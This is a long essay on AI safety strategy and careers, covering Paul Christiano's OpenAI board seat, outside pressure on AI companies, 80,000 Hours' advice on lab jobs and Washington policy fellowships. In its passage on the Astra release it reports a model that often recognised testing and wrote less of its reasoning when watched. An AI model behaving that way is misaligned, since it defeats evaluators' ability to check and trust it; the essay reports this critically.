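CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion* reports that OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit foundation that also shares in its financial success. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Christiano to its board. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board and a member of the Safety and Security Committee.

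Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these were rough personal estimates. They imply a risk of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years, so by his estimates a director who expects to serve for several years has good reason to start now. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing development where necessary, and sharing evidence about the dangers. He thought reaching an acceptable level would also require coordination within and between countries.

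Christiano's position has some advantages over Karnofsky's. Nobody had to make a grant to get it, he is one of the field's leading technical experts, and the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. The power to delay a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a popular chief executive, since few employees would leave over a month's delay. But it is limited, because the danger Christiano describes comes largely from AI that does AI research inside the company, which could begin before OpenAI released anything. The committee also already existed when OpenAI released Astra, the week before he joined. The researchers who tested that model had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez.

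His appointment also conflicts with another influential job. He has advised the American government on testing frontier models since 2024 and will continue to, but he will stay out of model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI. This precaution is proper, but the government loses some of his help on the subject he knows best. When few people have the right expertise, putting one of them inside a company can leave a gap elsewhere.

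Christiano said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This partly answers Hoffman's worry about lending a company legitimacy. It may not work, since many people will see that a famous safety researcher has joined OpenAI without ever reading his statement. But it gives outsiders a sensible test, and it shows that even a director with unusual access wants them to keep checking.

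### The case for pressure from outside

In November 2026 Wiblin argued that the movement needed many more people to do that checking and to make trouble when companies behaved badly. He wanted employees to object loudly and sometimes resign in public, journalists to uncover what companies were hiding, experts to explain why it was wrong, and campaigners to publicize it. He thought this work had achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff who come to see their employer as the villain will leave and that hiring will become hard. Public anger can also take effect within days, while legislation may take years.

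In November 2023, the threat of losing its staff forced OpenAI to reverse a decision, which supports him on one point. But those employees were protecting the chief executive from directors who distrusted him. A company that fears losing talent is attentive to what most of its valuable employees want, which may be safety, a high share price, or a leader they like. People applying pressure from outside therefore need to convince engineers and product managers as well as safety researchers, who are a small part of the workforce.

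Wiblin's first example was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing around Congress. It would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally proved, in a detailed case to a single court in Washington, that the threat was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state AI laws and seemed intended to take away the states' power to halt a model, though the leaked text didn't quite do so. Wiblin understood why Anthropic, which had been fighting with the Trump administration all year, didn't want to give federal officials wide discretion. He suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that one official couldn't block everything by refusing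 to act.

After a fierce reaction, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, Dario Amodei admitted that the company could have handled things better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, thought the company's first explanations had made things look worse and its later response was better but still troubling. The concession so far would let states set standards for evaluators and make rules about kill switches, but not halt a model, which was the power Wiblin cared about most. A few weeks of criticism did get a real result, but it is weak evidence for Wiblin's explanation, because Anthropic also had to worry about its reputation with legislators, and nothing he describes shows that it gave way for fear of losing staff.

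His second example points the other way. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in separate meetings at the same hour. By their account, it gave each of them a different reason, and Wiblin found all the reasons weak. OpenAI later referred to a more serious breach of trust but wouldn't say what it was. A company that was very afraid of losing safety researchers would presumably have tried harder to keep these three, or at least to explain itself. His third example is Google, which 80,000 Hours criticised for new clauses that restrict what staff can say. The clauses suggest that companies take public dissent seriously but can respond by making it harder.

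An older case fits Wiblin's theory better than any of these. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within about a week. Every employee who owned shares had a reason to be angry, whether or not they worried about AI. Ending the practice was also a simple demand that the company could meet without giving up much. Outside pressure probably works best on decisions like that one, and getting a company to delay a profitable model is much harder.

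### How the two strategies help and hurt each other

The 2024 case needed both former employees, who knew about the agreements, and journalists, who could make them public. Outside pressure also helps people who stay. A safety researcher asking for another week of tests as a favour can also warn that journalists or a state attorney general will want to see the results, which makes refusing a risk to the company. Wiblin asked Anthropic's staff to tell the company that the draft bill was a bad proposal, and thought the policy team would probably see reason if they kept up the pressure.

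But the same campaign can undermine the trust insiders depend on. According to Wiblin, reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* suggests that OpenAI's three dismissals grew out of an investigation into leaks. This doesn't show that any of the three leaked anything, but a manager who merely suspects safety staff of talking to journalists can stop telling them things. Even the discreet ones will then know less about what the company plans to do. Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* discusses a proposed law that would protect employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no law, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. It would make speaking out much safer, but no law can make managers confide in staff they distrust.

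The strategies also lead to opposite advice for employees about resigning. Wiblin's strategy works only if companies believe that people will leave, while Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. Most of the people he has spoken to who left over safety did not publicly criticise the company. They had found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Another commenter counted about six who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Someone who leaves quietly may well have good personal reasons, but gives up influence inside the company without putting any pressure on it from outside.

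One solution could be for different people to do the two jobs. Campaigners can be as rude as they like if nobody at the company has to answer for them. Separating the jobs is harder in a small movement, where campaigners, evaluators and employees often know one another and some depend on the same funder. A company or politician may well treat them all as one group.

### Researchers and Washington

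Some drafters of legislation already seem to think this way. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), Ethan Elasky, who works in AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that people involved in writing a bill described to him possible rules for a new class of government-licensed evaluators of AI models. One rule would admit only for-profit companies. Another would bar evaluators from hiring people who had recently left a frontier AI company, and a third would bar them from taking money from funders with links to such a company. The third rule might exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Rules like these could exclude both METR and Apollo Research. Elasky heard this in private conversations and can't share the drafts, so his account is weak evidence of what any bill will contain. But a legislator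 would understandably want evaluators to be independent of the companies they test, and the movement's close ties to those companies make the objection harder to answer.

Elasky's main point is that researchers underestimate their influence over regulation. When his colleagues discuss competition between AI companies, he says, the conversation tends to end with someone remarking that more regulation is needed, as if nobody in the room could affect its content. Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session, and several proposals already exist, most much more modest than a pause. The wording is still open because few voters follow the proposals closely and the parties haven't taken fixed positions. Members of Congress leave much of the detail to their staff, who sometimes write a bill or an amendment themselves. Many of these staff want to know more about AI but aren't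 sure whom to trust, and Elasky says they are particularly interested in talking to current and former employees of AI companies.

He asks researchers for only a few hours of their time. They should read the bills, decide what to change, find out whether their own representatives sit on a relevant committee, and ask the office for whoever handles technology. They should bring a memo of no more than three pages and mention that they live in the district. Those who want to do more could take a job in Congress or in a state government, perhaps through a fellowship. He also wants the field to have an ambitious bill ready in case a serious accident makes one possible, as the September 11 attacks did for the Patriot Act.

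A researcher can affect a clause in a bill by meeting congressional staff, without giving up a job or spending ten years rising through government, so the argument for seeking influence should treat influence and position separately. These meetings take little enough effort to be worth trying even if most achieve nothing, though Elasky warns that they suit people who can talk to those outside the technology industry. But staff give priority to their own constituents, and AI researchers are concentrated around San Francisco, which has only a few seats in Congress. One of those offices may warmly welcome its first well-informed visitor, but it will probably tell the fiftieth that it has already met several people from AI safety. A researcher who lives in Ohio, or grew up there and knows the local member's staff, may have a better chance of being heard.

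## Should someone worried about AI work at a company that builds it?

Joining OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is a much bigger step for a researcher than spending an afternoon briefing a congressional office, because the employer is building the technology the employee is afraid of. 80,000 Hours heavily revised its 2023 review of this choice in August 2024, and the new version was still on its website in 2026, with small updates. The overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but its advice on particular jobs is much more definite.

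### Jobs to take and jobs to refuse

The review favours four kinds of work: technical safety research and engineering, some governance research and advocacy, writing and applying the company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security. People in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer increases it overall. A security engineer who stops a hostile government from stealing a model does some good whatever the company's leaders are like. Insiders may also do better work than outsiders, because they can study stronger models, use more computing power and talk to the people who would have to follow a safety policy.

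Most other jobs at these companies mainly help build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. The review advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. The warning covers research on making models more capable, as well as business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. Ruth, the operations manager, could do a lot of good at METR but should normally refuse the same job at OpenAI. Exceptions include an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

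The review also says that a company might be careful enough to deserve help with all its work. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents the following year, apparently under its influence. But a company has this influence mainly while it is among the leaders, so it must keep building more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours compares this to walking a tightrope. It advises candidates to judge a company by costly actions, such as large investments and corporate deals, more than by its statements or what its staff believe.

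80,000 Hours says anyone who joins should be ready to quit. In 2023 it recommended savings of at least 6 to 12 months' living costs, and it now advises employees to keep money and intellectual influences outside the company. It also advises having friends elsewhere, so that employees don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. They should watch for changes in their job too, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles. It wants the people who take these jobs to understand the risks well and be less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure.

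That last condition is hard to apply, because people are poor judges of how easily others influence them. Savings are much easier to check. Someone who could live for a year without a salary has at least removed one reason to stay in a job they think is harmful.

### What changed in 2024

The revision made the advice noticeably stricter:

| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that could greatly reduce risk | "Many" | "Some" |
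| Changing the company from within | Among the main benefits of joining | A bonus, and probably not a big reason to join |
| Jobs that advance capabilities | Many, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might help | Refuse them unless you trust the company |
| Business jobs to avoid | Marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | These, plus product, design, communications, HR, sales and operations |
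| The leading companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific concerns about OpenAI |

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review because events over the previous year had made its staff more worried about these companies. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Then several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it, and it dissolved the team after the resignations.

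The public also learned that May that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Some of OpenAI's best-informed critics may therefore have been unable to speak in June 2023, when 80,000 Hours thought the leading companies seemed fairly safety-minded. 80,000 Hours bases its review partly on surveys of experts, and it could not allow for criticism it didn't know was missing.

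The revised 2024 review also moved most of the way towards the views of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who had told 80,000 Hours on its own podcast that its guidelines were very wrong. He thought it reasonable to take a real safety job at an AI company after checking that the work would not end up advancing capabilities. He objected to people building the dangerous technology themselves to gain career capital or a good influence over the company. A footnote in the review still does not rule out taking a slightly harmful job as part of a plan to do more good.

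The 2024 version of the review says that fine-tuning and other work done after a model's initial training probably speeds up AGI less than building bigger models does. This claim is now outdated, because companies have come to rely heavily on further training by trial and error to improve their models' reasoning. A candidate who takes a fine-tuning job because the review rates it less harmful has good reason to ask what the company now uses fine-tuning for.

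### What eleven experts said

Before writing the first version, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wanted to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. It chose people it considered especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full in *Anonymous advice*. It considers the answers reasonably representative, but half of those asked did not reply. Anonymity probably made the eleven franker, but it means readers can't tell which of them worked for an AI company.

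Of the eleven respondents, four mostly opposed such jobs, and the other seven accepted at least some of them, nearly always with conditions. One opponent argued that if AGI arrives before anyone knows how to give it the right aims, it will probably kill everyone, so the main effect of capabilities work is to bring that day closer. The respondent added that some safety problems will take years to solve even with an AGI to study, and imagined one that takes 20 years without an AGI and 10 years with one, in a world that survives only five years after AGI is invented. Those five years are enough for half the work, so if progress is steady, researchers must start at least ten years before AGI arrives.

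Another opponent cared most about secrecy. This respondent thought it unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or show off results that would attract more people to the field, and summed up the rule as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." The respondent advised people who needed a job in AI to look for a company that kept its research private and didn't advance the most powerful systems.

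Respondents who were more favourable to working at these companies thought that dividing research into safety and capabilities often made little sense. Interpretability, for example, had been at the edge of the safety field a few years earlier and was now one of its main long-term bets. One respondent expected important safety ideas to come from other areas that people still called capabilities work. This respondent also thought that safety researchers did much of their good by influencing colleagues, so worried people should work throughout the industry.

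Several answers gave criteria for choosing between jobs. One respondent advised against work that removes an obstacle to AGI, such as making it cheaper to train large models, unless it clearly helps safety or comes with careful precautions, but told students not to worry because most student projects have very little effect. Another supported junior jobs for people who wanted to learn and would stay in touch with others worried about AI, but supported joining a company to lobby it only at a very senior level.

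The least practical test came from a respondent who thought the greatest need was for the leading companies to trust one another. In this view, someone would make a significant contribution by leading one major company to think betrayal by another was 1% less likely. A 0.1% reduction might be too small to justify capabilities work, while 10% would be more than enough. No employee could measure such a change, and the figures make a guess look more precise than it is.

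### One researcher in 6,000

One of the favourable respondents tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase that number by 1/6,000. This seemed small to the respondent compared with the good a worried person could do by learning about the field and gaining influence in it.

Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of researchers and that AGI is otherwise ten years away. An average person who works on capabilities for the whole period brings AGI forward by about 15 hours, so everyone in AI safety loses 15 hours. If 1,100 people work on safety, as the 2025 count found, together they lose about 1.8 person-years of work. Two years in a junior capabilities job would lose the safety field about four person-months. If those two years make someone even modestly better at safety research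 for the rest of their career, they easily make up for the lost time.

The result changes if some people contribute much more than others. Another respondent argued that a few top researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress. Someone who contributes 100 times the average would bring AGI forward by about two months in ten years, and the safety field would lose about 180 person-years of work. No one could make up for that loss in a single career. Companies also hire selectively, so a candidate with an offer from OpenAI is probably well above average. The argument that one person makes little difference is therefore least reliable for the most talented people, whom the companies most want to hire.

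Counting every conference author may also make each person's share look too small, because most of them were not working on the largest models. If only 600 people do the work that decides when AGI arrives, each accounts for ten times as much of it, and the safety field loses nearly four years of work as a result of the junior employee's two years. But computing power may limit progress more than a shortage of people does, so an extra researcher would add less than a proportional share.

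The harm also adds up when many people rely on the estimate. If 300 people each decide that 1/6,000 is too small to matter and take capabilities jobs, they enlarge the field by 5% and bring AGI forward by nearly six months. This doesn't refute the argument, because 300 people might also do 300 times as much good, but the good may grow more slowly than the harm. A company learns less from its fiftieth worried engineer than from its first, and one of the opponents pointed out that conscientious people who join give up the effect they could have by refusing together.

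The respondent who made the estimate said it did not apply to "big actors" such as major funders. 80,000 Hours advises thousands of people and lists jobs, so it is more like a big actor than like one engineer. It quotes the estimate in a footnote to its review, and says it is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical acts. Telling readers that the 1/6,000 figure does not describe the effect of its own advice would also be sensible.

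### Can safety work speed up the race?

Safety research can make AI more useful, and so attract money and customers. The standard example is training on human feedback, which Christiano helped develop. It made models easier to control but also much better products, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much of this kind of research reduces risk overall, but notes that experts disagree about which projects do.

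One reader of the revised review argued that a safety project should be judged by how much it helps safety compared with how much it helps capabilities, not by whether it advances capabilities at all. An honest model is more useful to most customers, so avoiding all work that advances capabilities would mean that nobody tried to detect or prevent deception. Keeping the results secret from the companies would also defeat the purpose, because the companies have to use them. This seems right, but it makes a job title almost useless as a guide, so a candidate has to find out what the team is working on.

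A second defence is that going faster now might be safer. If companies delay while the world keeps making more chips, they might later build much more powerful systems very suddenly. OpenAI has used a similar argument for releasing models early. 80,000 Hours points out that Altman's plans for huge investments in chips conflict with this argument, since they would make sudden jumps more likely. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, objected more generally that demand from AI companies is part of the reason chip makers expand production, so slower AI development would probably mean fewer chips as well.

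The third defence is that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. OpenAI's release of Astra counts against this. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains why the testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe. About half the time it recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The two main ways to check the model, testing its behaviour and reading its reasoning, were both becoming unreliable. This is a strong reason to do more safety research, but it also shows that a company can fund good research and still release a model before finding out whether it is safe.

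### Respectability

Ellen's main objection is that safety staff make AI companies look more careful than they are. In other industries, he argues, engineers begin by limiting what a machine is for, where it will operate and who will use it. AI companies want to sell one system to everyone for almost every purpose, so their safety researchers spend their time patching products whose basic design they can't restrict. He considers these jobs close to ceremonial. The companies can still point to the work to avoid stricter laws or recruit idealistic engineers. He would rather they hired no safety staff and admitted that they were racing ahead recklessly.

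Someone who replied to Ellen thought that even a ceremonial job could be worthwhile. The reply argued that insiders can see what the company is doing and leave written records of their concerns, and that only they can blow the whistle. Capabilities researchers may also take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with a colleague who worries about it. Ellen agreed that whistleblowing could make a difference, and could see these employees' presence doing more good than harm if some of them really would expose bad practices. But he saw few signs that they would, and asked when they would act if they wouldn't act now.

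The question was fair in early 2024, when OpenAI's agreements still kept former employees from speaking out. Several have since criticised the company in public, which weakens his case a little. His comparison with other industries also proves less than he thinks, because a method that reliably detected deception would be valuable in a general-purpose model as well as a specialised one. But his point about advertising holds even when the research is good, because most customers and politicians can't tell whether a company acts on it.

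Experienced people in the movement have still chosen to join. Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours lists his essay about the move, and about safety-minded people working at AI companies, as further reading. Karnofsky had also gone to Anthropic after years at the same funder. Both know the arguments well, so their choices deserve some weight, but they come from the same small circle, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

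### Pay, colleagues and silence

Frontier AI companies pay well, and part of the pay often depends on staying for the first few years. This gives an employee who has lost faith in the company a strong reason to delay leaving. One reader of the revised review suggested giving away at least the difference between the company's salary and that of a safety job elsewhere, so that the money can't be the real reason for staying. This is a good rule for anyone who can afford it, though the job's prestige can still be a reason to stay. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still holds shares in a company they oversee.

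The influence of colleagues may be harder to resist than money. One of the anonymous experts had noticed that people at these companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that AI will be fairly easy to make safe, and thought this was largely due to wishful thinking and a desire to fit in. Another would not have been surprised to hear of a case of what the movement calls value drift, in which someone joined to learn about AI, made friends there and ended up calling the risk overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

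An employee may also change their mind because they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Those who accept the jobs may also have been less worried to begin with. Comparing employees' opinions with outsiders' can't separate these causes. Before joining, a person can at least write down what would make them more or less worried, and ask a friend outside the company to read it a year later.

Drift is clearly not inevitable. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned in September 2026, and *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. His experience makes his warning hard to dismiss, but he gained it by doing the kind of work that 80,000 Hours thought most likely to speed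 up dangerous AI.

80,000 Hours warns that companies may still find ways to control what people do after they leave. A candidate should therefore read the terms on confidentiality, criticism and shares before accepting the job, because refusing to sign something a few years later could cost far more.

### The job board

80,000 Hours' job board sends people to the companies its own review warns about. Ellen complained privately in May 2023 that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, including IT support and product management, and did not warn applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had named, and he published his complaint nine months later. It then removed another, for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. It also found that it had accidentally deleted the links to its review from these companies'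 listings, and restored them.

At that time the board deliberately included some jobs outside safety. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote in February 2024 that for some readers the best career step could be a job at one of these companies, even outside safety. The advice changed within months. In July, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board. He cited the broken promise to the superalignment team, the gagging agreements, Altman's treatment of the board and warnings from people who had left. He accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI if they understood its politics and had a plan, but he thought this was too difficult to ask of strangers through a list of vacancies.

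Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he had also lost confidence that OpenAI would give enough priority to preventing a catastrophe. Since the news that spring, the only OpenAI jobs he had listed were in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. He thought people in these jobs could still do important work, and said the board did not endorse the organisations it listed.

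Arnold asked how Barnes could tell a real safety job from a capabilities job with a safety label. He put the chance that one listed "alignment" position was mostly capabilities work at 60%. Barnes said he judged jobs mainly by OpenAI's descriptions of what each team was for, which he did not expect to be outright lies. He said he would change his mind about the alignment team if its published research didn't match its description. That test is reasonable for a team that publishes, though it can take a year or more to give a result, and it is less useful for a team that keeps its work private.

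Another commenter questioned whether the listings did any good. OpenAI is so famous that someone who learns of its safety jobs only through 80,000 Hours is unlikely to do them well. The listing might persuade a hesitant applicant, but probably by making the job look approved. A job board can still help by alerting a specialist to a particular vacancy in time to apply, but the benefit is small enough that a misleading impression could easily outweigh it.

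Much of the discussion then turned to warnings. People proposed dividing the board into employers that 80,000 Hours supported and those it didn't, or stating on each OpenAI listing that the recommendation did not cover the company's other jobs. One commenter compared 80,000 Hours to a credit rating agency, which is useless if it can't give a bad rating, and mentioned the harm done by the movement's praise of Bankman-Fried. Another said a survey could settle the matter, and that the existing approach was probably fine if fewer than 10% of users thought the board was endorsing these employers. Barnes rewrote the disclaimers, and Arnold considered the new versions better but still insufficient.

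There was already some evidence that people misunderstood the board. A forum user called Yonatan had asked on Twitter whether people knew that the board listed some jobs for building career capital, with no way to tell which jobs those were. Of the about 140 people who answered, 55% said they hadn't known and that it was important. People who answer such polls are not typical users, but if the true figure is even half as high, a short disclaimer is not enough. In September 2023, Yonatan said that changes to the board had addressed most of his criticism. In August 2026, he added that it looked misleading again.

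### What people already inside should do

By late 2026, 80,000 Hours was giving employees of AI companies much more urgent advice. On 22 October, Wiblin published eight "strategic updates" for them, which 80,000 Hours introduced by asking whether events had overtaken their projects. He advised them to reconsider whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, or to stop it from ending in disaster. If it wasn't, they should move at once.

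Wiblin's advice goes well beyond the 2024 review, which is mainly about choosing the right kind of job and then keeping it from turning into a different one. Someone in a safety job that the review recommends might still be working on a problem that won't matter in time. Wiblin's advice is good for a researcher whose project needs two more years and whose company may automate AI research within one. But people who move whenever forecasts change will leave a lot of useful work unfinished. A researcher two months from a result that the company has promised to use should probably finish the work.

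The advice about speaking up has also changed. The review tells employees to be selective about what they object to and spend nearly all their time doing their job well, because criticism is more persuasive from a high performer. That is hard to reconcile with *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, in which Wiblin urges loud objections and public resignations. Both approaches can be right for the same person at different times. Building a reputation makes sense only if there will be time to use it, and someone who already has one has little reason to wait before objecting.

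Objecting alone can be miserable. One reader of the revised review described reporting a bullying manager at a large media company when they were 23. No colleague would help until an investigation had begun, and although the company dismissed the manager, the reader resigned as soon as it was over. Another reader represented about 100 colleagues in an informal pay dispute, then faced intimidating meetings about trivial comments and became afraid to speak. Neither case involved AI, but both suggest that someone who plans to raise ethical objections inside a company should find allies first.

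A November 2026 essay, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, proposes a way to organise those allies. American labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, whether or not they form an official union. An employer can't dismiss them just for belonging to a group, planning demands together, or striking over working conditions. Many safety demands concern working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers and enough staff for safety teams. Demands about recursive self-improvement do too, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs. Employees who strike over something else lose their protection against dismissal, but the essay argues that companies would be very unlikely to dismiss dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each.

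Groups at different companies could also coordinate. If OpenAI told its researchers to build a model that was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, the researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse as well. According to the essay, such deals between workers attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. This is the essay's best idea because it addresses the competition that makes it so hard for one company to stop.

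The plan depends on researchers being nearly impossible to replace, but only some are. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at once that autumn. The law also generally excludes supervisors, who are likely to include some of the most influential researchers. If AI soon does most AI research, a strike will lose its force just as the dangers increase, so employees who want this power would have to organise while companies still need them.

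### Questions to answer before accepting

The review's advice to talk the decision over with people outside the company is easier to follow with specific questions. A candidate should be able to answer these:

- What will the job involve in the first six months, and who can change it? The answer should come from the future manager and, if possible, from someone who has left the team.
- Would the work still reduce risk if the company's leaders turned out to be careless? Security work probably would. Communications work probably wouldn't.
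- Who will use the results, and has the company ever delayed or changed a release because of this team's work?
- How much would the work speed up more capable AI, given that the candidate may be much better than the average researcher?
- Could a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a university offer work that is nearly as useful, with less risk of doing harm?
- How many months could the candidate live without the salary, and how much would they lose by leaving after one year?
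- What could they say publicly after leaving, and could the company take back any of their shares?
- What would make them resign, and which friend outside the company has a written copy of the answer?

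## How are people placed in government, and what do they do there?

Someone who decides against a job at an AI company can try for one in government, where few of the people who write AI policy have a technical background. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides keep coming to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models. An aide with no technical colleague to ask may have to rely on briefings from the companies the draft law would regulate.

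The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people who understand AI or biotechnology and pays them to work in Washington offices that need them. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said that while recruiting for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he found that technical people could rarely get policy jobs because hiring someone with no policy experience was too risky. Open Philanthropy incubated his fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

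### From application to first day

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 class. Candidates had until 30 August 2026 to apply. They answer written questions, do interviews and a short paid work test, and give references. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology, which can come from a job, a degree or serious private study, and doesn't require policy experience.

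Training runs from January to March. It is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs while they learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo for an official, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May the fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer, and nearly all find a place. They usually start in the summer, when the host begins directing their work and Horizon begins paying them.

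| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow (think tanks only) | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Horizon adds $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Fellows above the junior level may be able to renew for a second term. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The new senior level will test whether Horizon can avoid this, because most congressional staff earn far less than $190,000.

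The process takes about ten months from the deadline to the first day. That is reasonable for a career change, but it would use up most of the time Rodriguez thinks may be left. Horizon also runs a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as it can.

People who can wait can use a fellowship to avoid the slow climb from a junior civil service post, which 80,000 Hours warns about in its 2026 review of AI policy careers in the American government. A fellow can start in a senator's office or on a committee's staff. In the same review, 80,000 Hours also expresses concern about implementation, which is a reason to consider an agency as seriously as Congress.

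The work often has little to do with AI catastrophe. Zwetsloot's examples from the first two classes included checking AI tools for fairness and studying Russian biotechnology, and one fellow helped run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests. Victoria Houed, a fellow with a similar nonprofit called TechCongress, hoped to work on consumer protection and was sent to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that a person's committee, length of service and place in the leadership mattered more in Congress than having good ideas.

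### How many, and how many stay

Horizon's first two classes had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the movement's forum. A listing for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* on an effective altruist website gave a total of more than 85 current and former fellows in summer 2025, and the call for the 2027 class gives more than 100. The call doesn't give the number of applicants, so it is hard to tell how selective the programme is or how good the rejected applicants are.

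Horizon also reports that over 90% of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, including at think tanks. All these figures are Horizon's own, and the last one doesn't show how many of these people would have found policy jobs anyway. If half would have, the fellowship redirected about 45% of its fellows' careers. TechCongress, which has placed 140 people in 11 years, reports that two-thirds move into public service or nonprofits. Horizon's higher figure may partly reflect its selection, since Zwetsloot chooses people who want to stay.

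The closest thing to an outside assessment of Horizon is Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the organization to donors. Founders Pledge's researchers interviewed several fellows and other people in Washington policy. Every fellow said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but the researchers thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Horizon had placed about 50 people when they wrote. Repeating the assessment with the first classes would be more informative now, and following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be even more so.

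### Who may pay a public servant?

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and eligible nonprofits for a limited period. The home organisation can keep paying the salary. Borrowed staff are subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws and may not work on a matter in which they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest. Agencies have increasingly used the Act to fill important posts, and some members of Congress have questioned whether this is legal.

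Journalists often cite the same Act for fellows in Congress, but congressional offices mostly follow their own chamber's rules, which are fairly relaxed. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* says offices can make a fellow an offer just as they would an intern, without clearing it with anyone. The ethics committees will answer offices' questions. The Senate requires anyone who works full time in an office for more than 90 days to follow its code of conduct, whoever pays them. Under House ethics guidance, an office should not give a sponsored fellow duties that benefit the sponsor.

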